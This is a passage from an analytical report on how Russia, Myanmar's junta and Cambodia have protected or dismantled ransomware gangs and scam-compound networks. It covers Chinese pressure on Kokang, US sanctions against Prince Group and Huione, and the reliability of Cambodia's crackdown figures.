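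The theory is also difficult to prove wrong. If the police release a suspect quickly, the analysts conclude that the arrest was for show, but when a court kept Ivanov in detention, they called that "prosecutorial theater." Little short of a long sentence for one of Conti's leaders would count against the theory. Selective enforcement predates 2023, as the 2012 arrests and the REvil case show. The authorities may have become more active since 2023, but the analysts give no count of earlier arrests for comparison.

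### Corruption and rivalry

Recorded Future admits that its model leaves out bribery and rivalry between agencies, though both may explain a good deal. Grigory Tsaregorodtsev, an FSB officer in the city of Perm, discovered a group of hackers in 2016 and asked them for money instead of arresting them. The Record's *Ex-FSB officer sentenced to 9 years in prison for helping Russian hackers* puts the bribe at $1.7 million. In February 2022, investigators from the Interior Ministry, which runs the ordinary police, arrested six of the hackers, who then informed on him. His lawyers argued that he was guilty of fraud rather than bribery because he had sold protection he could not provide. In April 2024, a court sentenced him to nine years in prison.

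The arrests are hard to reconcile with a centrally managed market. The hackers sold the card details of Americans, so they had apparently kept to the bargain, and they had also paid for protection. Sherman offers several possible reasons for the arrests, including an American request and the use of the stolen cards by Russians who wanted to hide purchases from regulators. He doubts that the FSB's dealings with criminals are directed from the top. He thinks an officer's or a hacker's fate may depend on family connections, the purpose of the operation, or which agencies are feuding.

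Three more cases from 2026 support the same conclusion. In August a Moscow court sentenced three former policemen to between 12 and 14 years for stealing assets from clients of the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex (RIA Novosti, *Суд в Москве вынес приговор экс-полицейским за хищения на криптобирже*, 2026). In September an Interior Ministry officer, Anton Nesterov, received 13 years for selling a hacker a secret FSB database that held compromising material on the heads of the Finance Ministry and the central bank. The hacker had offered nine million roubles, about $109,000. *Caught stealing* (Kanev, 2026) cites a source who says the buyer was really an FSB informant. Some of the people the FSB arrested at the Moscow exchanges in August said on camera that they had thought they were working undercover for the FSB or the state's financial watchdog, though they may have been lying or have been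 lied to.

Rivalry between agencies could explain why Conti and Cryptex were treated differently. Some Conti members believed that the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards ransomware, while the police sided with the Americans. The Investigative Committee, not the FSB, took down Cryptex. Ivanov may have lacked a patron in the right agency, in which case no top official needed to compare his usefulness with Kovalev's.

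Corruption is only part of the explanation. Gangs with different patrons all avoid Russian victims, which suggests a rule that officers cannot waive for money. The state has also taken care to hide some of its dealings with hackers. In 2022 Russia imprisoned 21 members of a group called Lurk, after one of them had published material alleging that the FSB recruited them to hack the US Democratic Party. The authorities never mentioned the allegation, and no FSB officer is known to have been punished over it. The Kremlin has also brought convicted hackers home in prisoner exchanges, which no local officer could arrange. Most likely, the leadership sets the limits and officers below it make money by deciding whom to protect within them.

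### How active is the complicity?

A Russian agency that can detain nearly 100 people in one operation has the capacity to arrest ransomware operators, so Russia is a complicit host whether the Kremlin or individual officers block the arrests. How active the complicity is in each case remains disputed. Sherman (2022) objects to the phrase "Russian cyberattack" in *Untangling the Russian Web* because it hides how much the government's support and involvement vary.

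Evil Corp's espionage before 2019 would count as state-ordered on Healey's spectrum if the British agency is right. Conti's theft of files from Academi could fall anywhere from state-encouraged to state-ordered, depending on whether an official asked for them. Most ransomware attacks on foreign companies show no sign of officials doing more than taking bribes and ignoring the crime, which places them at about state-ignored or a little above it.

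The difference affects what foreign pressure can achieve. If the Kremlin decides who is safe, a foreign government that offers or threatens enough might persuade it to withdraw protection from a particular gang. If officers are selling protection for their own profit, obeying an order from Moscow to end it would cost them income, and some would probably warn their clients first.

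## How did China get the scam enclaves of Kokang dismantled?

Kokang is a small Mandarin-speaking district in northern Myanmar, on the border with the Chinese province of Yunnan. By 2023 it was a centre of online fraud aimed mainly at people in China. Beijing spent months asking Myanmar's rulers to close the scam compounds there, with little success. Then a rebel army attacked the district, and by the end of January 2024 the militia that guarded the compounds had collapsed and its leaders were in Chinese custody.

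### The families and the army

The Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA), an armed group drawn from the Kokang minority, broke away from a communist insurgency in 1989 and ran Kokang for the next twenty years. In 2009 the Myanmar army ordered it to become a border guard force, a militia partly under army command, and attacked when it refused. Min Aung Hlaing, who later led the 2021 military coup, commanded the operation on the ground. According to the Myanmar news outlet Mizzima, Bai Suocheng then left the MNDAA and founded the militia the army wanted.

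Bai's family came to dominate Kokang together with the Weis and two families named Liu. The BBC's *The Chinese mafia's downfall in a lawless casino town* ranks the Mings below these four families and calls their patriarch, Ming Xuechang, a henchman of Bai. The families held public office and controlled armed men. According to Global Times' *Documentary exposes Wei family's northern Myanmar telecom fraud crimes* (2026), Wei Chaoren sat in the national parliament, his younger brother, Wei Huairen, commanded troops, and the family drew government salaries for guarding the border. Liu Zhengxiang, another founder of the militia, headed a company called Fully Light.

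Kokang's gambling industry came before its fraud industry. Frontier Myanmar's *The Kokang casino dream* (2020) links the militia to three hotel casinos in Laukkai, the capital, including one that bears Fully Light's name. In March 2017 the MNDAA raided all three, took almost 300 staff hostage and reportedly stole tens of millions of dollars.

China's border controls during the pandemic helped the scam business to grow. *Checkpoints, conflict and scam logistics* (Peng 2026) draws on fieldwork in Yunnan to show that officials there stopped most people from crossing but let food, generators and building materials through. Casinos lost their visitors, but scam compounds could operate without them as long as supplies arrived, and the compounds' workers now found it very hard to go home. The militia ran some compounds itself and took a share of the profits from others, according to Crisis Group's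 *Scam Centres and Ceasefires* (2024).

The army was complicit. It had created the militia, and some of the businessmen whom China later wanted were close to Min Aung Hlaing. Radio Free Asia's Burmese service (2026), citing Chinese state media, reports that Wei Huairen told Chinese investigators his family had built its criminal business with the army's weapons and money. As a prisoner, however, he had a strong reason to spread the blame. The MNDAA's leader made a similar accusation in the Bangkok Post, but he was at war with both the army and the families.

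Even so, the army could not have closed the compounds simply by deciding to. The central government has never controlled Kokang directly, and the army held it through the families. Arresting them would have meant losing the militia and probably control of the border. Kokang therefore comes closest to what Arsenault and Bacon call a government-enabled haven, where a government tolerates a group it can no longer remove. The army had made itself dependent on the families by handing them the district in 2009.

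### Requests, arrests and shootings

China first tried persuasion. Its police say they persuaded 230,000 people involved in fraud abroad to return home between April 2021 and July 2022. But Peng cites a senior officer in Yunnan who complained that young people kept going back to Myanmar. In May 2023 Qin Gang, then foreign minister, toured the border and urged Min Aung Hlaing to act against the scam centres.

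Chinese officials also met the families' representatives three times, with little result, according to Global Times' *10-minute operation highlights China's decisive crackdown on northern Myanmar telecom fraud* (2026). That account comes from a documentary co-produced by China's police ministry, which had an interest in making Beijing look patient. Interviewed for the documentary before his execution, Bai Suocheng's son Bai Yingcang said the families realized China was serious only in September 2023, when officials came to the border and told them to end the fraud unconditionally.

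By then Chinese citizens were dying in the compounds. On 5 August 2023, armed men stopped more than 20 Chinese workers fleeing a compound and opened fire with assault rifles, killing six and wounding eight. Global Times' *20-plus Chinese nationals fleeing Myanmar scam compound shot at close range* (2026) gives a survivor's account.

On 5 September China's deputy police minister told Myanmar's police chief that a major crackdown was starting and that Beijing expected help. The United Wa State Army, which rules a larger enclave on the same border and has close ties to China, cooperated without being invaded. It arrested more than 1,300 Chinese nationals that month and handed them over. Kokang's authorities reported 377 detentions, according to Radio Free Asia (2023). In October the Wa army dismissed two officials wanted by China, both relatives of its chairman, as CNI Myanmar reports.

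China then arrested some of the Kokang elite inside China. On 1 October its police seized eleven Kokang businessmen who had come to Yunnan for a folk song festival and friendship games, according to ISP-Myanmar (2023), a Myanmar research institute. Crisis Group says Beijing had invited them.

Early on 20 October, guards at Crouching Tiger Villa, a compound in Laukkai that belonged to the Mings, shot at workers who were trying to escape and killed several. A rumour spread that four undercover Chinese police officers were among the dead. Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, repeated it online, and the Macau Daily Times treated his post as apparent confirmation. His post is thin evidence, and ABC 17 News' *How online scam warlords have made China start to lose patience* still calls the claim a rumour. Experts quoted in that article thought the killings severely tested Beijing's patience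 whether or not the rumour was true.

### The offensive and the warrants

A week later, on 27 October, the MNDAA and two allied groups, the Ta'ang National Liberation Army and the Arakan Army, attacked army positions across northern Shan State, which includes Kokang. They named the offensive Operation 1027 after the date. The MNDAA said it would strike at "telecom-fraud militias" and recover Kokang. The alliance also promised to bring down the military dictatorship.

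Many compound owners fled before the rebels arrived. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) reported that more than 7,000 people escaped from the compounds to China in the first three weeks, while the syndicates took many more to the Thai border.

China used the junta's weakness to demand that it hand over the scam bosses. On 12 November China issued warrants for Ming Xuechang and three of his relatives. The army sent a large force after them and handed the three relatives to China within four days. Ming died during the operation. The junta says he shot himself, while the MNDAA says soldiers executed him. The speed of the arrests suggests that the army could have caught the Mings much earlier. They were also the easiest family to give up, since they ranked below the four families the militia depended on.

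On 10 December the Chinese police named ten more suspects, including Bai Suocheng and two of his children, and offered rewards of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $13,700 to $68,500), according to Eleven Media. This put the junta in a much harder position because, as USIP explained at the time, handing over these leaders meant giving up Kokang, while shielding them would anger China. The MNDAA might also catch them first and hand them over to Beijing.

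The MNDAA had by then taken most of the district and surrounded Laukkai. Chinese mediators brought the two sides together in Kunming on 7 December, but a second round of talks broke down on 23 December. On 4 January 2024 the army abandoned its last base in Laukkai. Almost 2,400 soldiers, including six brigadier generals, left with their families under a negotiated withdrawal. Crisis Group calls it the most significant surrender in the army's history. A ceasefire followed on 11 January. On 30 January the junta sent ten Kokang leaders to China. It no longer held any territory in Kokang that it could lose by handing them over.

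### Returns, trials and executions

The junta, its militias and rebel groups handed over about 41,000 suspects to China in 2023, from Kokang and elsewhere in Myanmar. Global Times put the running total at more than 57,000 in October 2026. These figures are a poor measure of how many criminals China caught, because most of the people in the 2023 total were low-level scammers or trafficking victims forced to work in the compounds.

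Chinese courts have not always accepted coercion as a defence. Peng describes a 19-year-old who crossed into Myanmar in June 2020 and joined a money-laundering business in Laukkai. His lawyer argued that recruiters had lured him there and held him for over a month, and that he could not get home. The court sentenced him to eight years because accounts he controlled had moved 331 million yuan.

The family leaders received much heavier sentences. In September 2025 a court sentenced 11 members of the Ming group to death, and China executed them on 29 January 2026. They included Ming Xuechang's son and one of his grandchildren. NDTV reports five death sentences for the Bai family in 2025. In February 2026 a court in Shenzhen carried out four executions, including Bai Yingcang's.

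Courts in Fujian province announced the Wei verdicts on 13 October 2026. They sentenced Wei Huairen and two others to death, gave three defendants life imprisonment and jailed another 55 for up to 24 years. Xinhua's *China sentences 3 from northern Myanmar telecom fraud ring to death* (2026) reports that the group's gambling and fraud involved 12.2 billion yuan, around $1.8 billion. These were first-instance verdicts, and the case against the Liu family was still open that month.

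Investigators gathered some of the evidence in Kokang itself. CGTN's *Chinese police brave fighting to enter northern Myanmar scam compounds* (2026) describes them searching a compound for evidence of a fatal shooting while bombs fell nearby.

It is hard to tell how much all this has reduced fraud in China. Police registered 15.6 percent fewer telecom fraud cases in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. But the current run of monthly declines began only in October 2025, almost two years after the offensive, and police have also been warning millions of people about scams in person.

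### Did China approve the offensive?

Crisis Group argues that Operation 1027 needed Beijing's acquiescence, and that China, which has had ties to the MNDAA's leaders since the 1970s, must have known about the plan months ahead. Once the fighting started, Chinese diplomats called for a ceasefire but focused on telling the junta to show restraint and hand over suspects. They pushed both sides towards a truce only after the rebels had most of what they wanted. The Diplomat's *Chinese Authorities Issue Arrest Warrants for Criminal Kingpins in Myanmar's Kokang Region* (2023) describes the November warrants as the strongest sign up to then of China's tacit support.

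There is also good evidence that the rebels were following their own plans. The MNDAA had tried to retake Kokang in 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2018, before the scam compounds became a major concern in Beijing. The alliance was reportedly already preparing the 2023 offensive in early June, so the October killings cannot have prompted it. Chinese mediators were then holding peace talks between the alliance and the junta, which makes it less likely that China instigated the offensive. Crisis Group thinks the rebels added the promise to fight fraud to win China over.

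Most likely, then, the MNDAA attacked for its own reasons and China let it happen because the junta had refused to remove the families and the rebels were willing to. This explanation doesn't require China to have ordered the attack, and it also fits what happened when the rebels went further than Beijing wanted.

As early as December 2023, USIP saw China putting moderate pressure on the alliance to negotiate. In mid-2024 the MNDAA captured Lashio, the largest city in northern Shan State. China closed border crossings and cut electricity and internet services to MNDAA territory, and in April 2025 the MNDAA returned the city to the army while Chinese monitors watched. The MNDAA kept Laukkai, which was still its capital in June 2026, according to Burma News International's *MNDAA releases nearly 200 PoWs in Lashio*.

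### Why the pressure worked

China had more influence over the junta than any other foreign power, but its requests alone had failed for most of 2023. The situation changed when the MNDAA became able to take Kokang. Peng attributes the result to three things that coincided: the MNDAA's aims suited Beijing, its troops could seize the roads and border gates, and Chinese border controls worked in its favour.

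A comparison with Myawaddy, a town on the Thai border, supports this. Western sanctions, Thai power cuts and Chinese diplomatic pressure disrupted the scam compounds there, but nobody replaced the militia that protected them. Karen rebels took army positions in the town in April 2024 but withdrew within weeks. They were also less credible as opponents of fraud, because companies they owned had reportedly leased land to a scam syndicate.

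Geography gave China much of its leverage. Two crossings in northern Shan State, Chinshwehaw in Kokang and Muse further west, handled about 91 percent of recorded trade across the China–Myanmar border, so whoever held them needed China to keep its side open. The families' ties to China also made them easy to reach. Six of the ten suspects named in December 2023 had registered addresses in Chinese cities. Unlike wanted Russian hackers, who mostly stay at home, the Kokang businessmen travelled into China for a festival in Yunnan.

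Finally, many of the suspects and most of the victims were Chinese, so Beijing had a strong domestic reason to act and could try suspects in its own courts. A government that wanted to close a hidden AI training site might have neither advantage, since the staff could come from anywhere and there would be no victims to demand action while the model was still in training. However, the site would need a great deal of electricity, so a neighbouring state that supplied the power would have some of the leverage China had over Kokang.

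### The cost to Kokang and its neighbours

Civilians suffered during the change of rulers. On 23 December 2023, army air strikes near Laukkai killed several civilians, including Chinese citizens. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese authorities fire tear gas at people fleeing Myanmar fighting* cites a resident who said Chinese police and soldiers had used tear gas to drive people away from the border fence where they had fled. Videos showed a cloud of gas beside the fence.

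The crackdown also hurt other countries. Hundreds of syndicate leaders moved to Karen State and elsewhere, and USIP found that they were turning to victims outside China, especially Americans. Beijing had targeted the fraud that hurt its own citizens. Crisis Group urged China to use its influence against all organized crime on the border, including the drug trade, and to help the enclaves find legal sources of income.

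The Myanmar state lost the indirect control it had exercised over Kokang through the families, and the MNDAA now runs the district as it did before 2009. When the Chinshwehaw crossing reopened four months after the offensive began, the MNDAA reportedly took 70 percent of the tax on trade and left the junta 30. In July 2026 MNDAA troops tore down a checkpoint of the Kachin Independence Army, another rebel group, in a dispute over territory (Burma News International's *Tensions Rise in Northern Myanmar* (2026)). In October the MNDAA denied a Shan State committee's accusation that it was undermining the rights of other ethnic communities, according to The Star's *Armed group denies allegations of threatening ethnic rights and cultural heritage* (2026).

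## Who protected Cambodia's scam industry, and what did sanctions and prosecutions change?

Cambodia's government, unlike Myanmar's, controls nearly all of its territory, and no rebel army or militia kept the police out of the scam compounds in Phnom Penh or the port of Sihanoukville. The Cambodian People's Party has ruled for more than four decades, mostly under Hun Sen and since August 2023 under his son, Hun Manet. Several compounds belonged to men who sat in the Senate or advised the prime minister, and critics say these connections protected the compounds as effectively as the militia had protected those in Kokang.

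### The landlords

In September 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Ly Yong Phat, one of Cambodia's richest men, and five of his businesses. He was a senator and a leading member of the ruling party, and VOA reports that Hun Sen had made him a personal adviser in 2022. The Treasury accused him of a role in serious abuses of workers forced to run online investment scams. Workers who had escaped or been freed from his O-Smach Resort, near the Thai border, described beatings, electric shocks and demands for ransom.

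According to ABC News' *Cambodia decries US sanctions against one of its top tycoons*, the authorities had raided a casino run by Ly's business at least twice and rescued people held there both times, so the police could evidently get in. Ly had faced no trafficking charges. Cambodia's foreign ministry called the sanctions unjust and politically motivated, said they relied on unconfirmed reports, and praised his contribution to the economy.

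In the spring of 2026, the Treasury sanctioned a second senator, Kok An, a casino owner and longtime ally of Hun Sen, along with 28 other people and companies. It alleges that he collects rent from scam operators and supplies services including uniformed guards. Thailand had already issued a warrant for his arrest in July 2025 and seized assets worth more than $33.8 million. The Record's *US sanctions Cambodian senator for millions earned through scam compounds* adds that one of Kok An's daughters is married to one of Ly's sons. Two weeks before the sanctions, both senators voted for a new law with harsh sentences for running scam centres.

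The fullest study of the scam industry's ties to its protectors is *Policies and Patterns* (2025), by Jacob Sims, a visiting fellow at Harvard's Asia Center. Sims found that each compound seemed to have at least one Cambodian patron, who held the land and used his influence to keep the police away. Foreigners, mostly from China, ran the fraud, and some bought Cambodian citizenship through an investment scheme. In a $2 billion money-laundering case in Singapore, nine of the ten gang bosses held Cambodian passports. Singapore later deported eight of them to Cambodia, where, according to Sims, seven went back to their criminal businesses undisturbed.

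Sims also names people closer to the prime minister, Hun Manet. He lists Hun To, Hun Manet's cousin, as a director of Huione Group, a payments conglomerate that the United States accuses of laundering scam money. He also identifies interior minister Sar Sokha and Prince Group founder Chen Zhi as the two main investors in the Jinbei casino, which he describes as a scam compound. A stake in a casino does not prove that the investor knew about forced labour inside it, and no court has tested these claims.

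One possible explanation for the government's tolerance of the scam industry is that illicit money is deeply embedded in the ruling party's patronage system, as Loughlin (2024) argues in *Transnational Organised Crime Meets Embedded Corruption*. Sims builds on this work. On this account, the party stays in power by suppressing opposition, pays for the security forces' loyalty with money from favoured tycoons, and lets the tycoons earn that money as they like. Illegal logging was an important source of this money in the 1990s and 2000s, and fraud is a newer and much bigger one.

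Sims estimates the scam industry's revenue at about $19 billion a year, equal to 60 percent of Cambodia's GDP, by assuming that 150,000 workers each bring in $350 a day. With 100,000 workers, the estimate would be $12.5 billion. These are rough guesses, and scam takings are not the same as income that stays in Cambodia, but even a much smaller sum would be hard for a patronage network to give up.

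The study has weaknesses. Sims interviewed 51 journalists, academics, activists, diplomats and survivors, chosen for their knowledge of the industry, and many were already critics of the government. He interviewed no Cambodian officials. He had hired a Cambodian researcher to do so, but the authorities arrested the man shortly before the interviews were due to begin. The American aid agency USAID paid for part of the work, and Prince Group publicly rejected the findings, as HRC's *The Impact of Our Report Policies and Patterns* (2026) acknowledges. The evidence on ownership is stronger than the interviews because much of it comes from public records, although Ly's holdings disappeared from the commerce ministry's register soon after the United States sanctioned him.

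The government's defence has changed. In December 2024 Sar Sokha said that the state lacked the technical capacity to deal with increasingly sophisticated traffickers. After Amnesty International criticized the crackdown in June 2026, Chhay Sinarith, the country's top anti-scam official, replied that the organizers were abroad and beyond the reach of local police (The Star's *‘The masterminds are abroad’* (2026)). By September he accepted that the industry might have had protectors inside the country, saying that cases against an "owner, enabler or protector" needed time and evidence (AsiaOne's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026)).

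### The rise and fall of Prince Group

Chen Zhi was born in China and became a Cambodian citizen in 2014. He founded Prince Group around 2015 and built it into one of the country's largest conglomerates, with property, banking and an airline. He advised the interior ministry and then Hun Sen. According to Melbourne Asia Review's *How online scam centres have enabled crime syndicates to infiltrate Cambodia*, he also advised Hun Manet, gave $3 million to the government's COVID-19 response, and held the title of "okhna", roughly equivalent to "lord".

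Foreign investigators had been interested in Chen for years. Chinese court documents called Prince a "notorious transnational online gambling criminal group" and alleged that it had made at least 5 billion yuan, about $700 million, from illegal gambling. One of Sims's interviewees said that sources in the American and Chinese governments had confirmed investigations into Chen, but that neither government wanted the trouble of acting against a friend of the Hun family.

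That changed on 14 October 2025, when a federal court in Brooklyn unsealed an indictment charging Chen with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and to launder money. Prosecutors allege that he ran compounds across Cambodia where hundreds of trafficked workers carried out cryptocurrency scams under threat of violence. He allegedly kept ledgers of the scams run from each room, and told a subordinate that workers who caused trouble should not be "beaten to death". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds* also alleges that he and his executives bribed officials and used political influence in several countries to keep the police away. Chen is presumed innocent unless convicted. Prince Group calls the accusations "wild and unfounded".

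On the same day, prosecutors sought forfeiture of 127,271 bitcoins, then worth about $15 billion, in the largest forfeiture case the department had ever brought. They say the coins came from Chen's frauds and from laundering the proceeds, partly through the group's own cryptocurrency mining. This is a civil case against the property, so the government can win it without convicting or arresting Chen. Chen had held the keys to the coins himself, but the coins were already in American custody by then. The US Treasury and the British government also announced sanctions on Chen and his network that day.

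Less than three months later, on 7 January 2026, Cambodia handed Chen over to Chinese police, who escorted him from Phnom Penh to China. Cambodia's central bank put Prince Bank into liquidation that month. Li Xiong followed Chen to China on 1 April and Liu Ren on 17 June. Global Times' *Documentary discloses the moments when hoods removed* (2026), a Chinese state media report, calls both men key members of Chen's syndicate. Chinese police say Liu founded a group that ran several online gambling platforms and aggressively sought customers in China, according to Zhang's *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia* (2026).

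In July, China reportedly also charged Chen with intentional injury, which could bring the death penalty (Zhang (2026), in *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*).

Other governments kept finding more of the network. In June the US Treasury sanctioned nine more people and 26 companies. The main target was Hu Xiaowei, whom Japanese police had recently arrested in Osaka. The Treasury describes him as Prince's reputed second in command. It had already sanctioned him in October 2025, but under only one of his four aliases (Young, Davies and Yan, 2026, *US Slaps New Round of Sanctions on Cambodia’s Prince Group*). A bank that checked customers against that list could have missed the other three.

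Cambodia joined in later, and by October 2026 its investigators had linked 198 companies to Prince, frozen nearly $1 billion of the group's assets and begun asking Interpol to help find at least 29 people who had fled abroad (The Straits Times' *Anti-scam action sees US$1b in Cambodia’s Prince Group assets frozen* (2026)). On 5 November Singapore police arrested Karen Chen Xiuling, a director of several local companies believed to belong to Chen Zhi, at Changi Airport. The next day, Singh (2026) reported in *Woman linked to Cambodia-based scam syndicate Prince Holding Group to be charged* that she would face charges.

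### How the United States cuts a firm off from banks

American sanctions like those on Ly and Chen freeze any property the target has in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the target. Many foreign banks also drop sanctioned customers because they fear losing their American business.

The Treasury used a different power against Huione, Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act. This lets FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, declare a foreign institution to be "of primary money laundering concern" on reasonable grounds, without a conviction. FinCEN (2025) made that finding about Huione, saying the group had laundered money for Southeast Asian scam syndicates and North Korean hackers. It then barred American banks from holding correspondent accounts for Huione, starting 17 November 2025.

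A correspondent account is an account that a bank holds at a bank in another country. A payments firm in Phnom Penh with no branch in New York relies on a similar account at an American bank to send dollars abroad. Without such an account, the firm could still try to send its payments through a bank in Bangkok that has one. The rule therefore also requires American banks to take reasonable steps to keep Huione's payments out of other foreign banks' accounts, and to warn any foreign bank they have reason to think is serving Huione. The bank in Bangkok then has to choose between serving Huione and keeping its own access to dollars. Losing access to dollars is a serious threat to a Cambodian firm because Cambodians use dollars for much of their everyday business.

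Huione responded by changing its name. Its payments arm, Huione Pay, had lost its Cambodian licence by March 2025. In June the National Bank of Cambodia listed a new company, H-Pay, as a licensed payments firm. By November H-Pay's signs had replaced Huione Pay's at the headquarters and several branches, and callers to a Huione Pay hotline were being told to use H-Pay's app. At one scam compound, H-Pay was the only permitted way to pay for things.

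FinCEN (2026) recounts this history in a proposal to extend the ban to H-Pay and any "successor entity", meaning anyone who takes over Huione's assets or continues its business under a new name. The National Bank reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence in April 2026, but FinCEN expects another replacement.

H-Pay's licence reflects badly on the Cambodian government. Regulators had just closed Huione Pay when they approved H-Pay, which FinCEN links to it and whose first address was in the same building as a bank reportedly tied to Huione. They may have been protecting the owners or checked the application carelessly. Despite its new name, H-Pay suffered a run on its deposits, after which a notice on its door in December 2025 offered customers a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". FinCEN does not say what caused the run, but depositors had reason to worry about a firm that might lose access to dollars.

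The rule affected Huione's cryptocurrency business less, because customers paying in cryptocurrency don't need a correspondent account. The research firm Chainalysis estimates that Huione's online marketplace, Haowang Guarantee, handled at least $49 billion in cryptocurrency from 2021. Merchants there sold money laundering and other services to scammers. Huione also issued its own digital dollar, which it advertised as impossible to freeze. The marketplace ran on the messaging service Telegram, which reportedly banned it soon after FinCEN first proposed its measure in May 2025. Haowang then announced that it was closing and sent its customers to Tudou Guarantee, another marketplace in which it had bought a stake.

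### Counting the crackdown

Cambodia's nationwide crackdown began in July 2025, before the American indictment. Its published totals all count from that month, so no total should be smaller than an earlier one. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), from the state news agency Agence Kampuchea Presse, gives the totals to June. Associated Press' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) reports the totals Chhay Sinarith gave in August, and Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026) reports the totals he gave in November.

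| Total from July 2025 to | Sites | Foreigners deported | Suspects in pre-trial detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 737 shut down | 21,100 | More than 2,200 |
| 20 August 2026 | 624 raided | 58,266 | 3,477 |
| October 2026 | 972 subject to a crackdown | 23,760 | 5,032 |

Only the detention figures rise steadily. The number of deportations nearly triples by August and then falls by more than half, which a running total can't do. The August figure covers people whom the authorities "rescued and deported", so it may include a wider group than the other two, or it may be wrong. The site counts could reflect different definitions of a raid and a closure. The number of casino licences revoked falls from 19 in June to 18 in October, and the number suspended falls from 30 to 10, presumably because some of the suspended casinos have reopened. Without a full list of the raided sites, nobody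 outside the government can reconcile these numbers.

Amnesty's count and the government's measure different things, so both could be accurate. Bloomberg's *Cambodia's 'performative' crackdowns fail to stop scam centres* (2026) reports that Amnesty identified 86 compounds operating in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier. Amnesty counts the compounds open at one time, while the government counts the places it has acted against since its campaign began. A gang that moved after each of three raids could add three sites to the official total and still have one compound open. The government's "locations" can also be as small as a single apartment in Phnom Penh, whereas a compound can hold thousands of people. The rise from 53 to 86 may partly mean that Amnesty got better at finding compounds.

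More damagingly, Amnesty found evidence of state intervention at only 24 sites, although officials said they had acted against more than 250 scam centres. Different definitions may explain some of that gap, but not why, according to Amnesty, the authorities failed to investigate and close some of the country's best-known compounds.

On 28 August the government announced that Cambodia no longer had any scam compounds. Amnesty's count was four months old by then, so it cannot disprove this. But a month before the announcement, the governor of Banteay Meanchey province had said that Poipet, a casino town on the Thai border, was still not clear of scams, even after more than 200 operations had been broken up in the province (The Star's *Cambodia dismantles more than 200 scam operations but says Poipet remains uncleared* (2026)). The official total also kept rising after August. The government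 can answer that it claimed only to have eradicated large-scale operations, and that the later raids hit small ones.

Independent groups disagree about how much has changed. Mark Taylor, who formerly ran an anti-trafficking programme in Cambodia, sees credible signs that significant scam operations and recruitment continue. Michael Brosowski of Blue Dragon, a charity in Vietnam that helps trafficking victims, says some compounds have certainly closed. Calls to his organization from trafficked people have dropped drastically, though not to zero. Because the drop came during a year of mass raids and deportations, it most likely reflects a real fall in the number of captives, though it could also mean that guards have taken away more phones or that recruiters have turned to other nationalities. Compounds on the border faced the Thai military as well as the police. Thai strikes hit some of them,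 and Thai soldiers were inspecting one in O-Smach in April.

The government says it acted against "involved officials" as well as closing sites, but police arrested almost none of the powerful people named by Washington. Sims expected something like this. His study describes "show crackdowns", which ease foreign pressure and push out smaller operators, leaving the business to better-connected ones. When Cambodia promised to stop illegal logging between 2013 and 2015, the authorities went after small operations and auctioned the timber they seized, and a logging tycoon close to the government was able to bid for it. In 2022, operators of prominent scam compounds mostly knew about police raids in advance, and the sites reopened within months.

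The crackdown since July 2025 has been larger than earlier ones. Police had never before arrested anyone as prominent as Chen, and in March 2026 lawmakers unanimously passed a law with sentences of up to life in prison. Jönsson (2026), introducing an interview with Sims, suggests that the crackdown may be a way to hide the regime's complicity. It could be both a larger crackdown and a cover-up, since a government that wants to protect its senators has a good reason to close the compounds that draw attention to them.

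### Why China and not the United States?

Chen faced charges in Brooklyn, and the United States had done the most to expose him, yet Cambodia sent him to Beijing. One ordinary legal reason is that Cambodia has an extradition treaty with China but not with the United States. China also had its own claims, since Chen was born there and Chinese courts had been looking into his gambling business for years.

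However, governments sometimes hand people over without a treaty, and Cambodia had political reasons to prefer Beijing. China is its closest partner and had pushed it to set up an anti-scam task force in February 2025. A trial in Brooklyn would probably have made public any evidence about which officials Chen paid. Chinese prosecutors can keep such evidence secret, and state television decides what viewers see of the case. If a Chinese court sentences him to death, American investigators may never question him. No public evidence shows that Cambodian leaders sent him to China to keep such evidence secret, but sending him there benefited anyone who had taken his money.

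It is also unclear whose pressure led to Chen's arrest. He was arrested soon after the indictment, the sanctions and the loss of $15 billion had turned him from a rich patron into a liability, but China may already have been asking for him. An American official quoted by The Record accuses Beijing of tacitly letting compounds continue as long as they leave Chinese citizens alone. If so, China's interest in Chen was narrower than Washington's. The United States kept the bitcoins but China got Chen, which shows at least that a host state can cooperate fully with one government while giving another very little.

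Sanctions alone achieved much less against Ly. Eight months after the Treasury sanctioned him, Sims reported that his known compounds were still operating and that builders were working on an enormous new complex behind his hotel in the town of Koh Kong. Mech Dara, a journalist who had covered the industry, was arrested within weeks of the sanctions on charges that many observers considered illegitimate. Part of the difference may be that Chen lost a fortune that American authorities could reach, whereas Ly's wealth, as a landlord, is mostly in Cambodia. Chen may also have been easier to give up, as the Mings were among the Kokang families, because he was an immigrant whose standing depended on his money, while Ly belonged to the ruling party's inner circle.

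### Where Cambodia belongs on the spectrum

Until 2025 Cambodia was a complicit host. If Sims is right, officials granted citizenship to known criminals, warned operators about raids and silenced reporters. On Healey's scale that counts as state-shaped crime, in which the government gives private criminals some support. The higher grades would require officials to have chosen victims or directed particular frauds, and there is no public evidence that they did.

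Chen's arrest makes it hard to argue that the police could not reach powerful suspects. In Arsenault and Bacon's terms, Cambodia looks like a government-sponsored haven, where the state tolerates a group it could remove. Incapacity was still part of the problem. Sims himself found "profound government capacity gaps", and tracing the owners of 198 companies would strain even a better-equipped police force. But these gaps cannot explain why officers freed captives from a senator's casino and took no action against the senator.

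Sims thinks the leadership may regard scam money as essential to its survival. If it does, Cambodia resembles Pakistan, whose army risked splitting if it attacked Lashkar-e-Taiba. But the government has closed many compounds in its crackdown and is still firmly in power, which counts against the strongest version of this theory. Since 2025, foreign-born bosses such as Chen have lost the government's protection, while the Cambodian senators who allegedly housed the business appear to have kept it.

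## Why do criminals settle in special economic zones and casino enclaves?

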